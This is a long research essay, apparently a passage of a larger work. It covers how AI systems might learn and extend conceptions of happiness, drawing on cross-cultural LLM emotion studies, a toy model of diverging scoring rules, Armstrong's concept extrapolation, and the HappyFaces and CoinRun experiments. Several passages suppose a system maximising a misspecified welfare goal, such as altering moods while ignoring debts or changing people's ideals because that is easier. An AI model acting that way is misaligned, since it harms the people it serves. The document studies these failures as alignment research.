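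The English and Japanese patterns of emotion words correlated at only 0.055 when a separate model had learned each language, but at 0.485 in a single model that had learned many languages. Learning the languages together seems to make the Japanese pattern more like the English one. The single-language models had also learned from different kinds of text, which may have exaggerated the difference between the languages.

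Havaldar and colleagues then asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 how they would feel in 19 situations, such as guests keeping their shoes on indoors. They either asked in English, adding a sentence such as "You live in Japan", or translated the question. Pairs of fluent speakers rated the Chinese and Japanese replies as less appropriate than the English replies to prompts that named a country. Asked in Japanese about confronting a friend at the friend's house, GPT-4 answered that it would be fun and exciting. The translated question used a word that can also refer to a contest, so the model may have treated the visit as a game.

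In *Tears or Cheers?*, Dai, Shen and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test with 17 models. They collected everyday scenes that people from different cultures interpret differently. White lanterns, for example, suggest mourning to many East Asian viewers but may look peaceful or festive to others. For each of seven languages, at least five native speakers chose one of 14 emotions for each scene, and the majority's choice counted as the right answer for that language.

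On written scenes, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, agreed with the native speakers 47 per cent of the time on average. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed on 62 per cent of the English scenes and 30 per cent of the Japanese ones. These scores cover only difficult cases, because the researchers kept scenes for which AI models had predicted different emotions in different languages and dropped the rest.

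For the choice between calm and excitement, the kind of error matters more than the score. Dai and colleagues sorted the emotions by valence and arousal, and calculated for each group

bias = (model's labels in the group − native speakers' labels in the group) / all scenes.

Most models predicted too many activated emotions and too few quiet ones, and they missed quiet, unpleasant feelings especially often in Japanese. For written scenes, GPT-4o had a bias of 14.2 percentage points towards pleasant, activated emotions. That would mean choosing one for 442 of 1,000 scenes when native speakers did so for 300. Claude Sonnet 4.5 leaned towards unpleasant, activated emotions by 10.6 percentage points.

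A welfare-learning system with this bias would tend to overlook contentment. However, the way Dai and colleagues group emotions exaggerates the problem for pleasant feelings. They count "happiness" as activated, although on the usual map of feelings it is neither activated nor quiet, and they count awe and desire as quiet. A model that answered "happiness" too often would therefore look biased towards excitement. Their counts for each emotion are more convincing, because they show models choosing "surprise" and "amusement" too often and "contentment" too rarely, at least for scenes with pictures.

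Models also differ in how animated their own language is. *REGARD* (2026) compares models that respond expressively to people, places and traditions with models that respond evasively. The expressive models scored 0.12 to 0.23 higher on arousal for every kind of subject but hardly differed in valence, so a company that checked only whether its chatbot sounded positive would miss the difference.

### Playing an American

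Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Expressing Social Emotions*, tested whether models could stand in for people from a given culture. They compared the models with a human study in which 598 European Americans and Latin Americans rated how strongly they would express various emotions in everyday situations. European Americans gave higher ratings to emotions that set a person apart, such as pride, and Latin Americans gave higher ratings to those that tie people together, such as friendly feelings. The researchers told six models to answer as someone from the United States, Mexico or Chile, and collected 190 answers to each question.

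All six models wrongly simulated Americans as expressing the emotions that tie people together more strongly than those that set people apart. A shortage of data is an unlikely explanation, since American text is so plentiful. Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings may reward models for friendliness, which would then affect how they portray Americans. In *Affective connotations according to LLMs*, Combs, Dametto and colleagues (2025) found that three models' estimates of the emotional connotations of words were too extreme, and were closer to human judgements for English words than for French or German ones.

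The simulated people were also too alike. To measure this, Bhattacharyya and colleagues calculated how many points of the six-point scale the answers effectively used,

N = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the share of answers at point i. If every answer is a 4, N is 1. If answers divide equally between 4 and 5, N is 2, and if they spread evenly over the scale, N is 6. Real Americans had an average N of 4.94 and the simulated ones 2.79. Raising the models' randomness setting made little difference in most cases and did not reliably bring the answers closer to people's. The models' ratings also correlated more strongly with one another (0.72) than with people's (0.47), so asking several models gives less independent evidence than it seems to.

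In the surveys of ideal affect, individuals within a culture differ from one another much more than cultures do, and the simulations lose a large part of that individual variation. This seriously limits the use of simulated respondents to learn what is good for people.

Human benchmarks can mislead too. *CULEMO* (2025) had annotators from several countries label the same 400 events. In the German data, 87 per cent of the events were labelled "no emotion", compared with 50.5 per cent in the English data. Germans may react less to such events, or the annotators may have understood the task differently. Either way, a model that copied the German labels would seem well adapted to German culture.

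### One model in two languages

*Cultural tendencies in generative AI* (Lu, Song and Zhang, 2025) reports that GPT and ERNIE also answer differently in Chinese and in English. Their answers in Chinese were more interdependent, presenting a person mainly through relationships with others, and more holistic, paying more attention to context. Their answers in English were more independent and analytic. By Tsai's account, interdependence should go with valuing calm, so a user in Shanghai might get advice that favors calm more when writing in Chinese than when writing in English.

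Comparing one model's answers in two languages is useful because only the language changes, but it can't show that the model has taken up a culture. Languages differ in how formal or wordy the text about a topic tends to be, and a translated questionnaire is never quite the same as the original. Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of "cultural tendencies" in LLMs*, dispute the finding, arguing that such tendencies are fragile.

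Hu and colleagues got mixed results when they compared the same two languages. When the models explained why a colleague was always late, they gave slightly more weight to the group in Chinese than in English (d = 0.34), as Lu and colleagues would predict. The second test was sorting words, in which East Asians more often pair things that belong together, such as a seagull and the sky. Language made no overall difference to how the models sorted them, though ERNIE made fewer such pairings in Chinese than in English.

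The language of a question affects AI systems' answers on some subjects. Osmonbekov (2026), writing in Fortune, describes research in which GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English. The article also describes a study in Nature that traced such effects to Chinese state media in the training data. This effect is easy to explain, since a government had filled the Chinese text with its own views. No one has shown that writing about calm or good fortune has a comparable effect.

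Prompting AI models in a culture's own language often makes their answers less accurate for that culture. Bhattacharyya and colleagues got answers closer to those of real Mexicans and Chileans when they prompted models in English instead of Spanish. Dai and colleagues found a similar effect when they tested Google's Gemma 3 on Japanese scenes with pictures. Its accuracy was 44 per cent with instructions in English, 39 per cent in Arabic and 30 per cent in Japanese. Offering a chatbot in someone's own language therefore doesn't guarantee that its answers will better reflect their idea of a good life.

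### Values that change with the wording

To study models' cultural leanings, researchers often give a model the questions from a national value survey, turn its answers into scores, and look for the countries with the nearest scores. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) uses questions closely related to happiness, such as how important it is in private life to keep time free for fun, or to practise moderation, "having few desires". The model must reply with a single number and no reasons. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) asks about each culture in 20 languages, which helps separate the effect of language from that of country.

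Studies using this method have repeatedly found that models cluster near Western countries on the Inglehart–Welzel map, which places countries by how traditional they are and how much they value self-expression. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) confirms this for 12 models but casts doubt on how precisely they can be placed. For 49 of 117 combinations of model and question, the variation caused by how the question was asked was greater than the differences between models. Changing the tone of the prompt moved a model by up to 2.4 units on the map, about the distance between some countries.

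*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) is harsher, finding that trivial changes of format often shifted models' answers by more than real cultures differ, and that careful prompting did not make a model answer consistently like people from a chosen culture. When the researchers tried to predict a model's position on some values from its position on others, the resulting groupings were close to random. If the same is true of feelings, a model's questionnaire score for calm is a poor guide to what it would recommend in situations the questionnaire doesn't mention, and a welfare-learning system would have to extend its conception of happiness to such situations.

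In the experiment by Bhattacharyya and colleagues, changing the format of the question changed the result for all six models. Real Latin Americans expressed their emotions more strongly than European Americans did. When the models rated each emotion separately, only Mistral and Qwen matched this. The researchers then asked which of two people, one from each culture, would be more expressive. GPT-4o mini, Gemini, DeepSeek and Phi tended to name the Latin American, whereas Mistral did so only 14 per cent of the time and Qwen 2 per cent.

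People's answers also depend on wording, but models' answers appear to depend on it more. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) found that models were less consistent with themselves than samples of real answers to the World Values Survey, particularly in languages other than English. It also warns that models tend to agree with whatever a question proposes. A model with this tendency would rate calm, excitement and moderation all highly, which may partly explain the near-perfect scores on the ideal-affect questionnaire.

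The Western leaning has appeared in many studies with different questions, so these results don't show it is an illusion. But they make it unsafe to say that one model is "more Japanese" than another, or to use a model's survey answers as a measure of what it would do for people.

### Scoring AI on human flourishing

Some researchers have begun to score models on how well they serve people's lives, which requires a theory of what a good life is. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), written by a team that includes researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, makes human flourishing a goal for AI.

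*Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (2025) introduces the Flourishing AI Benchmark, a project directed by the technology company Gloo. The benchmark takes its theory from the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele, who defines flourishing as "a state in which all aspects of a person's life are good". It covers seven areas: character, close relationships, happiness and life satisfaction, meaning, health, financial stability, and faith. Other AI models grade many of the answers. None of the 28 models in the first round scored above 72 out of 100.

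On VanderWeele's definition, neither the prosperous but gloomy farmer nor his cheerful neighbour in a ruinous year is flourishing. The definition requires both good feeling and good fortune, and it makes happiness only one part of a good life. It is closer to the everyday definitions that Delle Fave and colleagues collected than to any questionnaire on ideal affect.

The benchmark combines its seven area scores using a geometric mean, which multiplies them and takes the seventh root. This choice also reflects a view about welfare. A model that scored 90 in six areas and 30 in one would have an ordinary average of 81.4 but a geometric mean of 76.9, so high scores make up for a low one less than they would in an ordinary average. Someone who thought that enough happiness could compensate for a lack of faith would want a different formula, and would also ask why a model advising an atheist should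 lose marks for neglecting faith.

A benchmark of this sort can measure how closely a model's answers fit the benchmark's theory of a good life. Finding out whether that theory is right, or whether people who follow the answers do better, would require tracking users over time.

*Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025) compares models' predictions of people's life satisfaction with survey answers from 64 countries. The predictions reflected broad influences such as income and health, but they varied less from country to country than people's answers did and were less accurate for countries that rarely appear in the training data. A system that relied on such predictions would therefore be least accurate for the people whose own reports it had seen least.

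### Whose ratings and whose wishes

If training on human ratings pushes models towards constant friendliness, it matters who the raters are. Companies disclose little about them. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, a 2022 paper by Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, describes an early version of this training. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. They agreed with one another on about 73 per cent of comparisons. The pooled surveys of ideal affect don't include Southeast Asians among the groups they compare, so they don't show which feelings the Southeast Asian raters would favour.

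The raters also followed written instructions about what makes an answer good, so their ratings mix their own taste with the company's. A preference for a brisk, cheerful reply could come from either. Their task was to judge whether an answer was helpful, truthful and harmless, and did not involve how anyone would like to live.

People in different cultures may want different things from AI. Xiao Ge, Chunchen Xu and colleagues, including Tsai, surveyed European American, African American and Chinese respondents for *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* (2024). Compared with European Americans, Chinese respondents thought it less important to control AI and more important to feel connected to it, and they were more willing to let AI influence people. African Americans resembled each of the other groups in some respects. The researchers call the evidence preliminary.

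These wishes resemble the goals of influence and adjustment that Tsai uses to explain ideal affect. They also affect how to interpret ratings. A user in Beijing may give a warm, talkative chatbot five stars because she felt connected to it, while a user in Boston may give five stars because the chatbot did exactly what she asked. Neither rating shows whether the user would rather be calm or excited, so a system that treated ratings as evidence about happiness would instead be learning what people like in a chatbot.

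## How the same judgements support different extensions

Suppose a welfare-learning system had better evidence than researchers have gathered so far, such as people's exact ratings of how good each state was for them. Those ratings would still come from the ordinary range. A model with only two quantities shows how far rules that nearly agree within that range can disagree outside it.

### Two rules that nearly agree

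Let every state have a valence v, from −1 for very unpleasant to 1 for very pleasant, and an arousal a, from −1 for very quiet to 1 for very activated. These limits are the ordinary range. Two rules then score how good a state is:

A = v + 0.1a

B = v − 0.1a

Both rules give pleasantness the most weight. Rule A adds a small bonus for activation, so it slightly favours excited states over calm ones, and rule B does the opposite. The weight of 0.1 is illustrative, and it is small because the measured differences between cultures are small.

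For any state, the two scores differ by 0.2a, which is at most 0.2 in the ordinary range. The rules rank two states in opposite orders only when the gap in valence between them is less than a tenth of the gap in arousal. This happens for about 6.5 per cent of pairs drawn uniformly from the whole range. The states in these pairs always differ in valence by less than 0.2, and people's judgements are probably least reliable when the difference is that small.

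Among ordinary states, even a system that maximised the wrong rule would do little harm. The best ordinary state under rule A is as pleasant and as activated as possible (v = 1, a = 1) and scores 1.1. Rule B gives that state 0.9 and gives 1.1 to an equally pleasant state that is as quiet as possible.

Suppose the system can now reach any arousal from −10 to 10, while valence still cannot exceed 1. A system that follows rule A will choose v = 1 and a = 10, and one that follows rule B will choose v = 1 and a = −10. Each choice scores 2 by the rule that produced it but 1 − 1 = 0 by the other rule, the same as a neutral state. By rule B, people would have been better off with an ordinary pleasant afternoon, which scores about 1, than with the state rule A chooses.

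If M is the most extreme arousal the system can reach, the state each rule chooses scores 1 + 0.1M by that rule and 1 − 0.1M by the other. At M = 20, the other rule's score is −1, as bad as an ordinary state of complete misery. The disagreement grows with the system's power, even though people's judgements stay the same.

### What the straight line assumes

This result depends partly on the model's simple form. The model assumes that each extra unit of arousal is worth the same, however much a person already has. It also adds arousal to valence without letting the two interact, so rule A scores panic above dull gloom when both are equally unpleasant, and someone who loves excitement might not agree.

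The model also assumes that a state can be perfectly pleasant at an arousal of 10 in either direction. There may be no such state, because a person that activated might feel only panic, and a person that quiet might be unconscious. The model also extends the range of arousal but not of valence. If valence could reach 10 as well, each system's choice would score 11 by its own rule and 9 by the other's, the same proportions as in the ordinary range. The reversal therefore requires a system that can push arousal much further than valence.

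People who like excitement might still want only a limited amount of it. The table compares three versions of rule A. The second uses tanh(a), which is close to a when a is small but never rises above 1, so the bonus for activation levels off at 0.1. In the third, the bonus is largest at a = 1 and then shrinks.

| Version of rule A | Score | Largest difference from the straight line in the ordinary range | Score of the state v = 1, a = 10 |
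|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | v + 0.1a | 0 | 2 |
| Levels off | v + 0.1 tanh(a) | 0.02 | 1.1 |
| Peaks | v + 0.1a − 0.05a² | 0.05 | −3 |

In the ordinary range, these versions stay within 0.05 of the straight line, which is a quarter of the largest gap between rules A and B. Outside that range, the same state is the best available, barely better than ordinary joy, or far worse than misery, depending on the version.

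If both rules levelled off, they would never differ by more than 0.2, and choosing the wrong one would matter about as little as it does today. But levelling off wouldn't keep a system near the ordinary range. The bonus would still rise very slightly, so a system that maximised the score would raise a person's arousal from 3 to 10 for a gain of 0.0005. To prevent this, the rule would also need a penalty for leaving familiar states.

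### When feelings and fortune come apart

Nobody can be very activated and very quiet at the same time, but a person can have both good feelings and good circumstances. A system that could fully supply both would not have to choose between the feeling and fortune readings of happiness. However, one may be much easier to supply than the other. In ordinary life, paying off a family's debts is a good way to cheer them up, so systems could learn either reading from the same approvals. If a system that learned the feeling reading could change moods directly, it could keep the family cheerful while bailiffs emptied their house. A system that learned the fortune reading could pay the debts and cure every illness, but leave a depressed father as he was.

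The fortune reading alone also supports different extensions. A lucky event in ordinary life is good for the person, lies outside her control and could easily have gone otherwise. Suppose that a system makes a farmer's harvests succeed whenever she asks. The harvests are good for her, but she controls them and they do not depend on chance, so she is no luckier than a customer who receives the goods he paid for. If the system helps her secretly instead, she will think she is extraordinarily lucky. She will be right that she did not control the harvests, but wrong that they succeeded by chance.

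The early Greeks attributed luck to a good spirit, so they might have thought an AI system could supply it by filling the spirit's role. But if luck means chance, nobody can supply it on demand. If a system ran a lottery and let everyone win, no one would be luckier than anyone else.

So the fortune reading has at least two extensions. If happiness is favourable circumstances, however they come about, a system can provide it without limit. If happiness is good things that come by chance, a system that guaranteed them would destroy that happiness. People who define happiness by their family's health would probably accept the first, since healthy children are just as much a blessing when a vaccine protected them. But circumstances can be too favourable. A woman who could not fail at anything might stop caring whether she succeeded, because the result would no longer depend on what she did.

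### Armstrong's proposals

Armstrong treats cases like these as a general problem with giving goals to AI. His essay *Declustering reclustering and filling in thingspace* imagines a superintelligent system that must make humans happy. Its designers define humans as featherless bipeds with broad flat nails, and happy humans as those who smile and have high levels of certain hormones. These definitions work fairly well for things that exist today. But a tiny toy robot with a painted smile and some hormones around its processor would also fit them, and a system that maximised the number of happy humans might build such robots. The more powerful the system, the more it can create things that fit the definitions but don't yet exist. Armstrong proposes starting instead with the set of actual happy people and having the system extend that set as we would, cautiously where the old features are no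 longer reliable.

For this, a system has to notice that its goal has become ambiguous. *Reward splintering for AI design* proposes a measure. The system keeps many candidate rewards r, each with a weight

w(r) = exp(−d(r) − c(r)),

where d(r) is how far the candidate departs from the labelled data and c(r) is how complex it is. Let m(r) be the highest expected value the system could reach by maximising r. The measure is then

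Σ w(r) m(r) − m(Σ w(r) r).

It compares what the system could achieve by maximising each candidate separately with the best it can do for the weighted mixture.

Rules A and B each get a weight of one half, so their arousal terms cancel out in the mixture. In the ordinary range, each rule can reach 1.1 but the mixture can reach only 1, so the measure is the difference, 0.1. When arousal runs from −10 to 10, each rule can reach 2 and the mixture still only 1, so the measure rises to 1. A system with an alarm set between 0.1 and 1 would detect the problem before it acted.

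However, the alarm depends on which candidates the system considers. If it considers only the straight version of rule A and the version that levels off, the same state (v = 1, a = 10) is best under both, so the measure is zero. The system would push people to that state without warning, even if the true version peaks. The penalty for complexity makes this mistake more likely. If a curved rule fits the data as well as a straight one but counts as one unit more complex, its weight is only e⁻¹, or 37 per cent, of the straight rule's. The system would then favour the straight rule for its simplicity, which is not evidence of how much excitement people want.

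The essay suggests responding cautiously to an alarm by using a smooth minimum, which roughly means scoring each state by its least favourable candidate. For rules A and B, the lower score is always v − 0.1|a|. The best state is then perfectly pleasant and neither activated nor quiet, and both rules score it 1. This protects people if either rule is right, but not if both omit something that matters. For example, a system whose candidates all concerned feelings would still do nothing about the family's debts.

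Armstrong asks for extra caution when the system's own actions break a correlation. A system that learned to enforce the law while the law was fixed might become able to change it. Likewise, if a system's goal is to match people's feelings to their ideals, changing the ideals might be easier than changing the feelings.

He also argues that a system should check each new extension against its original training data, not against its previous extension. For example, a system that could at first measure only feelings might conclude that people approved of pleasant ones. If it later learned to measure circumstances but consulted only that conclusion, it would find no ambiguity. By going back to the original approvals, it might find that good circumstances explained them about as well as pleasant feelings did.

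### The HappyFaces test

Aligned AI, the company where Armstrong did some of this work, turned a simple version of the problem into a benchmark called HappyFaces. The labelled pictures show either a smiling face with the word "HAPPY" written across it or an unsmiling face with the word "SAD", so the labels could refer to either the faces or the words. An algorithm trained on them also receives unlabelled pictures in all four combinations, including smiling faces marked "SAD". It must build two classifiers, one that sorts pictures by expression and one that sorts them by word.

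Aligned AI tests both classifiers on new pictures, a quarter of them from each combination. An algorithm that read the words for both tasks would get every picture right on one task and half of them right on the other, averaging 75 per cent, so only scores above that count as progress. The problem is harder when few of the unlabelled pictures are mixed. Aligned AI reported that its method scored 92.5 per cent when a tenth of the unlabelled pictures were mixed, and averaged 90.3 per cent across shares from zero to 30 per cent. DivDis, an earlier method from other researchers, worked best when about half of the pictures were mixed.

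Once an algorithm has both classifiers, it can ask a person to label one mixed picture. The answer also settles what the labels meant in every other picture, so it is much more useful than an ordinary label.

HappyFaces shows that a program can find two meanings in data that fit both, but its designers made this easier than it would be for happiness. They knew there were two features, and the unlabelled pictures fall into four distinct groups, so an algorithm could find the groups first and then combine them in two ways. A welfare-learning system wouldn't know how many features to look for. It would also lack the mixed examples, since no one has lived at an arousal of 10. And the person who answers the question about the picture already knows whether he wanted the program to read faces or words, whereas most of us could not say so quickly whether by happiness we meant pleasant feelings or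 good circumstances.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, then applied Aligned AI's ACE method to a program that acts. CoinRun is a video game that rewards the program for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. The researchers then put the coin in random places and gave no further rewards. A program that always moved right got the coin in 55.5 per cent of levels, and a normally trained one in 59.1 per cent, mostly because the coin lay in its path.

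The ACE program explored 50 of the new levels and produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. When it pursued the average of the two, it got the coin in 65.4 per cent of levels. When a person chose once between two pictures to show which reward was correct, it got the coin in 71.7 per cent. ACE is proprietary, so outsiders can't easily check it, and the experiment covered only one game. Pursuing both goals worked partly because a player can fetch the coin and then go right. Rules A and B can't be combined this way, because no single state has an arousal of both 10 and −10.

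Later work has been more cautious about what such methods can achieve. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, point out that when a misleading correlation is complete, the data do not determine the correct generalisation. They propose learning a set of concepts that fit the data instead of just one. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) analyses a simple setting in which one version of DivDis finds the right rule only when the unlabelled data are balanced. Armstrong's *Value generalisation Theory of Change* (August 2026) still listed solutions to the components of the problem among the things a small, funded research team might produce.

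### What further judgements could settle

More judgements from the ordinary range can settle some of these questions. Suppose the judged states cover that range evenly and each rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. About 170 ratings would then separate rule A from rule B by three standard errors. Separating the straight version of rule A from the one that levels off would take nearly 200,000, because a slightly flatter straight line fits the curve almost perfectly. Even those ratings would show the curve only up to an arousal of 1, and it could go in any direction beyond that.

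Real judgements would not cover the range evenly either, since people who are doing well may also tend to be lively. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) gives a mathematical version of this problem, in which the reliable feature can be impossible to identify, even with unlimited data, when a misleading correlation is the same in every environment that supplies the data.

Different cultures might provide the variation. If people approve of lively lives in one country and quiet ones in another, a system could look for what predicts approval in both. It would probably keep valence and discard arousal. That would be sensible if the preference for excitement or calm were an accident of the data, but a serious mistake if the preference were part of what each group meant by a good life.

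The system's choice of questions also matters. A common method is to ask about the cases the system is least sure of. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) argues that this fails when the training data contain a misleading correlation, because the system's confidence rests on the same correlation. A system that had mistaken liveliness for doing well would be quite sure that a quiet, contented widow was doing badly, so it would never ask about her. Armstrong's proposal avoids part of this problem because his system would ask the question that best separates candidate goals that fit the data well but are hard to maximise together.

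Questions that separate the feeling and fortune readings may not need to be extreme. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication of the CoinRun experiment in which the coin could appear anywhere in the last fifth of the level during training. That was enough for the program to find coins anywhere in the level. By analogy, judgements about real people who are gloomy in good circumstances or cheerful in bad ones could do much to separate the two readings.

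The shape of the wish for excitement is harder to learn, because the evidence has to come from outside the ordinary range, though not necessarily far outside it. For a perfectly pleasant state with an arousal of 2, the three versions of rule A give scores of 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0. With the same random error as before, about 250 ratings of that state would be enough to tell them apart. A system could extend the range a little at a time and stop when ratings began to fall. People who have already lived near the edges of the range, such as long-term meditators or those who have recovered from mania, could also report on states that few others know.

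These ratings also have a weakness, because living in a new state can change what people want. Someone who has spent a month at an arousal of 2 may approve of it because the month changed her preferences, much as the eight-week meditation course made people value calm more. It is then unclear whether the system should trust her judgement from before the month or after it.

*Concept extrapolation key posts* holds that training data are always insufficient, and treats extending a concept as a skill that people have to some degree and a well-designed AI would need to a greater degree. Armstrong also distinguishes wishes that people have but haven't expressed from wishes that are undefined. Asking more questions helps with the first kind. But hardly anyone has formed a view about decades of unbroken serenity, so someone asked about it may make up her mind on the spot.

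## Which conception should be extended

People who have never considered decades of unbroken serenity cannot yet tell a welfare-learning system whether to provide it. The system's designers therefore need reasons beyond the judgements it has collected for extending one conception of happiness instead of another. They should first check whether the conceptions conflict. If two groups merely use the word "happiness" for different things, the system may be able to serve both without choosing.

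### Two concepts or two ideals

In *Verbal Disputes*, the philosopher David Chalmers counts a dispute as verbal, roughly, when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what some expression means. He takes an example from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving, so that the trunk always stays between them. People agree on these facts but argue over whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "going round" the squirrel means being north of it, then east, south and west. He doesn't if it means being in front of it, then to its right, behind it and to its left. People who see both meanings have nothing left to argue about.

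People often can't say exactly what they mean by a word, so Chalmers offers a test that doesn't need definitions. We ban the suspect word and look for a sentence without it that the parties still dispute, and that would settle the original question if they agreed on it. If we find one, they disagree about more than the word.

Suppose one villager calls the prosperous but gloomy farmer happy and another says he isn't. Both agree that his debts are paid, his children are well and his mood is low. If they also agree about how well his life is going for him and what would improve it, they differ only over the word "happy". Cohnitz (2020) notes in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* that the right response to such a verbal dispute seems to be to declare it over. But if one thinks the farmer's life is going well and the other thinks it is going badly, they really disagree about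 what makes a life good.

The philosopher Daniel Haybron has long argued that writers on happiness mix up different subjects. In *Two philosophical problems in the study of happiness* (2000), he distinguishes three senses of the word and holds that empirical research concerns only one. His Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Happiness* (2011), concentrates on two. In one sense, happiness is a state of mind, and it makes sense to say that it isn't worth much. In the other, it is a life that goes well for the person leading it, and calling someone happy is a value judgement. Two people who agree about Genghis Khan's moods and conquests may still disagree about whether he was happy in this second sense, because they value different things.

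The feeling reading belongs with the first sense, but the fortune reading is harder to classify. Someone who calls the farmer happy may be describing only his circumstances, or may mean that his life is going well because of them. Only the second claim competes with the view that a good life consists of good feelings.

Most English speakers seem to distinguish "being happy" from "doing well". The Happier Lives Institute's *What does happiness mean?* (2025) cites work by Kneer and Haybron in which most laypeople did so. The Institute also reports that about two thirds of people define happiness as an emotional state. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Happiness* cites survey evidence that the everyday concept mixes psychology with evaluation. People who mix the two may hesitate to call a torturer happy, however good he feels.

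Chalmers also points out that words can matter a lot, as when a court decides what a contract or a law covers. Similarly, if a welfare-learning system is told to "make people happy", its interpretation of "happy" determines whether the farmer gets a better mood or better harvests. Designers could avoid this by dropping the word and having the system record feelings and circumstances separately, but they would still have to decide how much each contributes to a good life.

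The disagreement over calm and excitement survives Chalmers's test. Two people can agree that both moods are pleasant, and that happy people are in pleasant moods, yet disagree about which mood is better to live in. They might be unable to state their disagreement if "better" were banned as well, but Chalmers allows for this, because a few words, perhaps including "good", may express ideas so basic that people cannot restate a real dispute without them.

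Even so, calm and excitement need not exclude each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal on which happiness includes tranquillity, vitality and joy as separate parts of a person's emotional condition. Someone can have plenty of each over a month, but the ideals conflict when a person has to choose one permanently.

### A permanent mood

Suppose a system can offer two safe treatments, one that makes a person permanently serene and one that makes a person permanently elated. The two states are equally pleasant. The treatments are irreversible, nobody can have both, and neither affects memory, intelligence or health. Naomi, a forty-year-old nurse in Chicago whose parents came from Osaka, is fairly content and asks the system whether to have one. On a questionnaire about a typical week, she rated calm 5 and excitement 4.

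At least five rules could guide the system's reply. It could follow her culture, her own stated ideal, or what she would want on reflection. It could apply one conception that its designers believe is correct, or it could act only where the conceptions agree.

### Following her culture

People learn what to want partly from the stories, faces and customs around them, and what they learn may suit the life they lead. If Tsai is right, calm helps people who spend much of their time adjusting to others. A system that ignored this would probably spread the ideals of whichever population supplied most of its data, which today would often be Americans.

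But it isn't clear which culture is Naomi's, and a midpoint between two cultures can misdescribe people who belong to both. In the 2006 study, Chinese Americans did not fall between European Americans and Hong Kong Chinese.

Even when a person has only one culture, knowing her group barely improves a guess about how much excitement she wants, because people within a group vary so much. Differences within East Asia and between age groups are as large as the gap between East Asians and European Americans, so the system could equally well have sorted people by country or year of birth. The system would also be stereotyping Naomi by treating her according to what other people with Japanese parents want. If it gave such people calm stories and calm moods from childhood, they might well grow up to want calm, which would seem to confirm its guess.

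Defenders of this rule can reply that culture should supply only a first guess, which the system revises as it learns about the person. A standard formula from psychological testing shows how far it should revise. If X is a person's own rating, m her group's average and r the reliability of the rating (the share of the variation in ratings that reflects real differences between people), the best estimate of her true wish is

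rX + (1 − r)m.

Suppose r is 0.8 and two groups' averages differ by 0.3 points. If one person from each group gives the same rating, their estimates differ by 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 points. Once people have answered for themselves, their culture changes the estimate very little.

Culture is therefore most useful when a system knows nothing else about a person and a mistake would do little harm, as when a chatbot greets a stranger. Neither condition holds for Naomi. The cultural evidence would not settle her case anyway, because Americans' questionnaire answers conflict with their behaviour, and the questionnaires asked about an ordinary week, in which people can have both calm and excitement.

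### Following her stated ideal

Naomi's ratings favour serenity. If the system follows her own answers, it avoids the problem of groups. It also respects the widely shared liberal idea, which Haybron discusses in connection with life satisfaction, that each person decides how well her own life is going for her.

However, the card-game experiments showed that people's ideals can shift with their role. If Naomi wants calm because her ward is frantic, becoming calm would remove her reason for wanting it. She might also leave nursing at forty-five to run a business, and then want energy more than calm. Her ratings describe the typical week of a forty-year-old nurse, but the treatment would last for the rest of her life.

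Naomi could also be wrong about what would satisfy her. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) describes a man, Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would follow his request without helping him. Similarly, Naomi might ask for serenity because she thinks it will make her a better nurse, but it might leave her too relaxed to notice that a patient is getting worse.

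For most purposes, a system can deal with changing ideals by asking people again and keeping its actions reversible. This works for music, holidays and the tone of a conversation, but Naomi's treatments are permanent, and the system can't rely on asking her afterwards. Haybron describes a cancer patient who is more satisfied with his life after the diagnosis because he now looks at it differently, though he may believe that he is worse off. A treatment that made Naomi serene would probably lead her to look kindly on most things, including the treatment, and one that made her elated would probably make her enthusiastic about it. Either treatment could therefore cause her to approve of it, so her approval might not show that it was the right choice.

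A refusal deserves more weight than a request. Yudkowsky thinks that a helpful person shouldn't act on a guess about a friend's deeper wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept that. But Yudkowsky doesn't think a powerful genie would help Fred by granting a disastrous wish just because Fred insisted. If Naomi declines, the system has no need to look further, since she can change her mind later, but if she accepts, it still has reason to check whether she is making a mistake.

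### What she would want on reflection

According to ideal-adviser theories, also called full-information accounts, what is good for someone is roughly what she would want for herself if she fully understood, in imagination as well as intellect, her situation and the lives open to her (summarised in a review by Norlin, 1995).

The philosopher Don Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, explains why such theories are attractive. A thirsty person stops wanting a drink on learning that it is poison. Someone who wants to see a man hanged stops wanting this on learning that the man is the defence lawyer, not the accused. In each case, the later wish seems better because of the extra information.

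Yudkowsky applied a similar idea to everyone at once. He proposed that an extremely capable AI should begin by working out humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", meaning what we would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. It would act on those wishes only where they agree. For each person, the system would estimate three quantities:

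- Spread is how unpredictable the extrapolated wish is. Naomi's spread is large if her wish depends on which job she happens to take next year.
- Muddle is how far the wish contradicts itself. Naomi is muddled if she would miss excitement when serene and miss peace when elated.
- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to her as she is now. It is short if she would readily agree, and long if she would find the wish incomprehensible.

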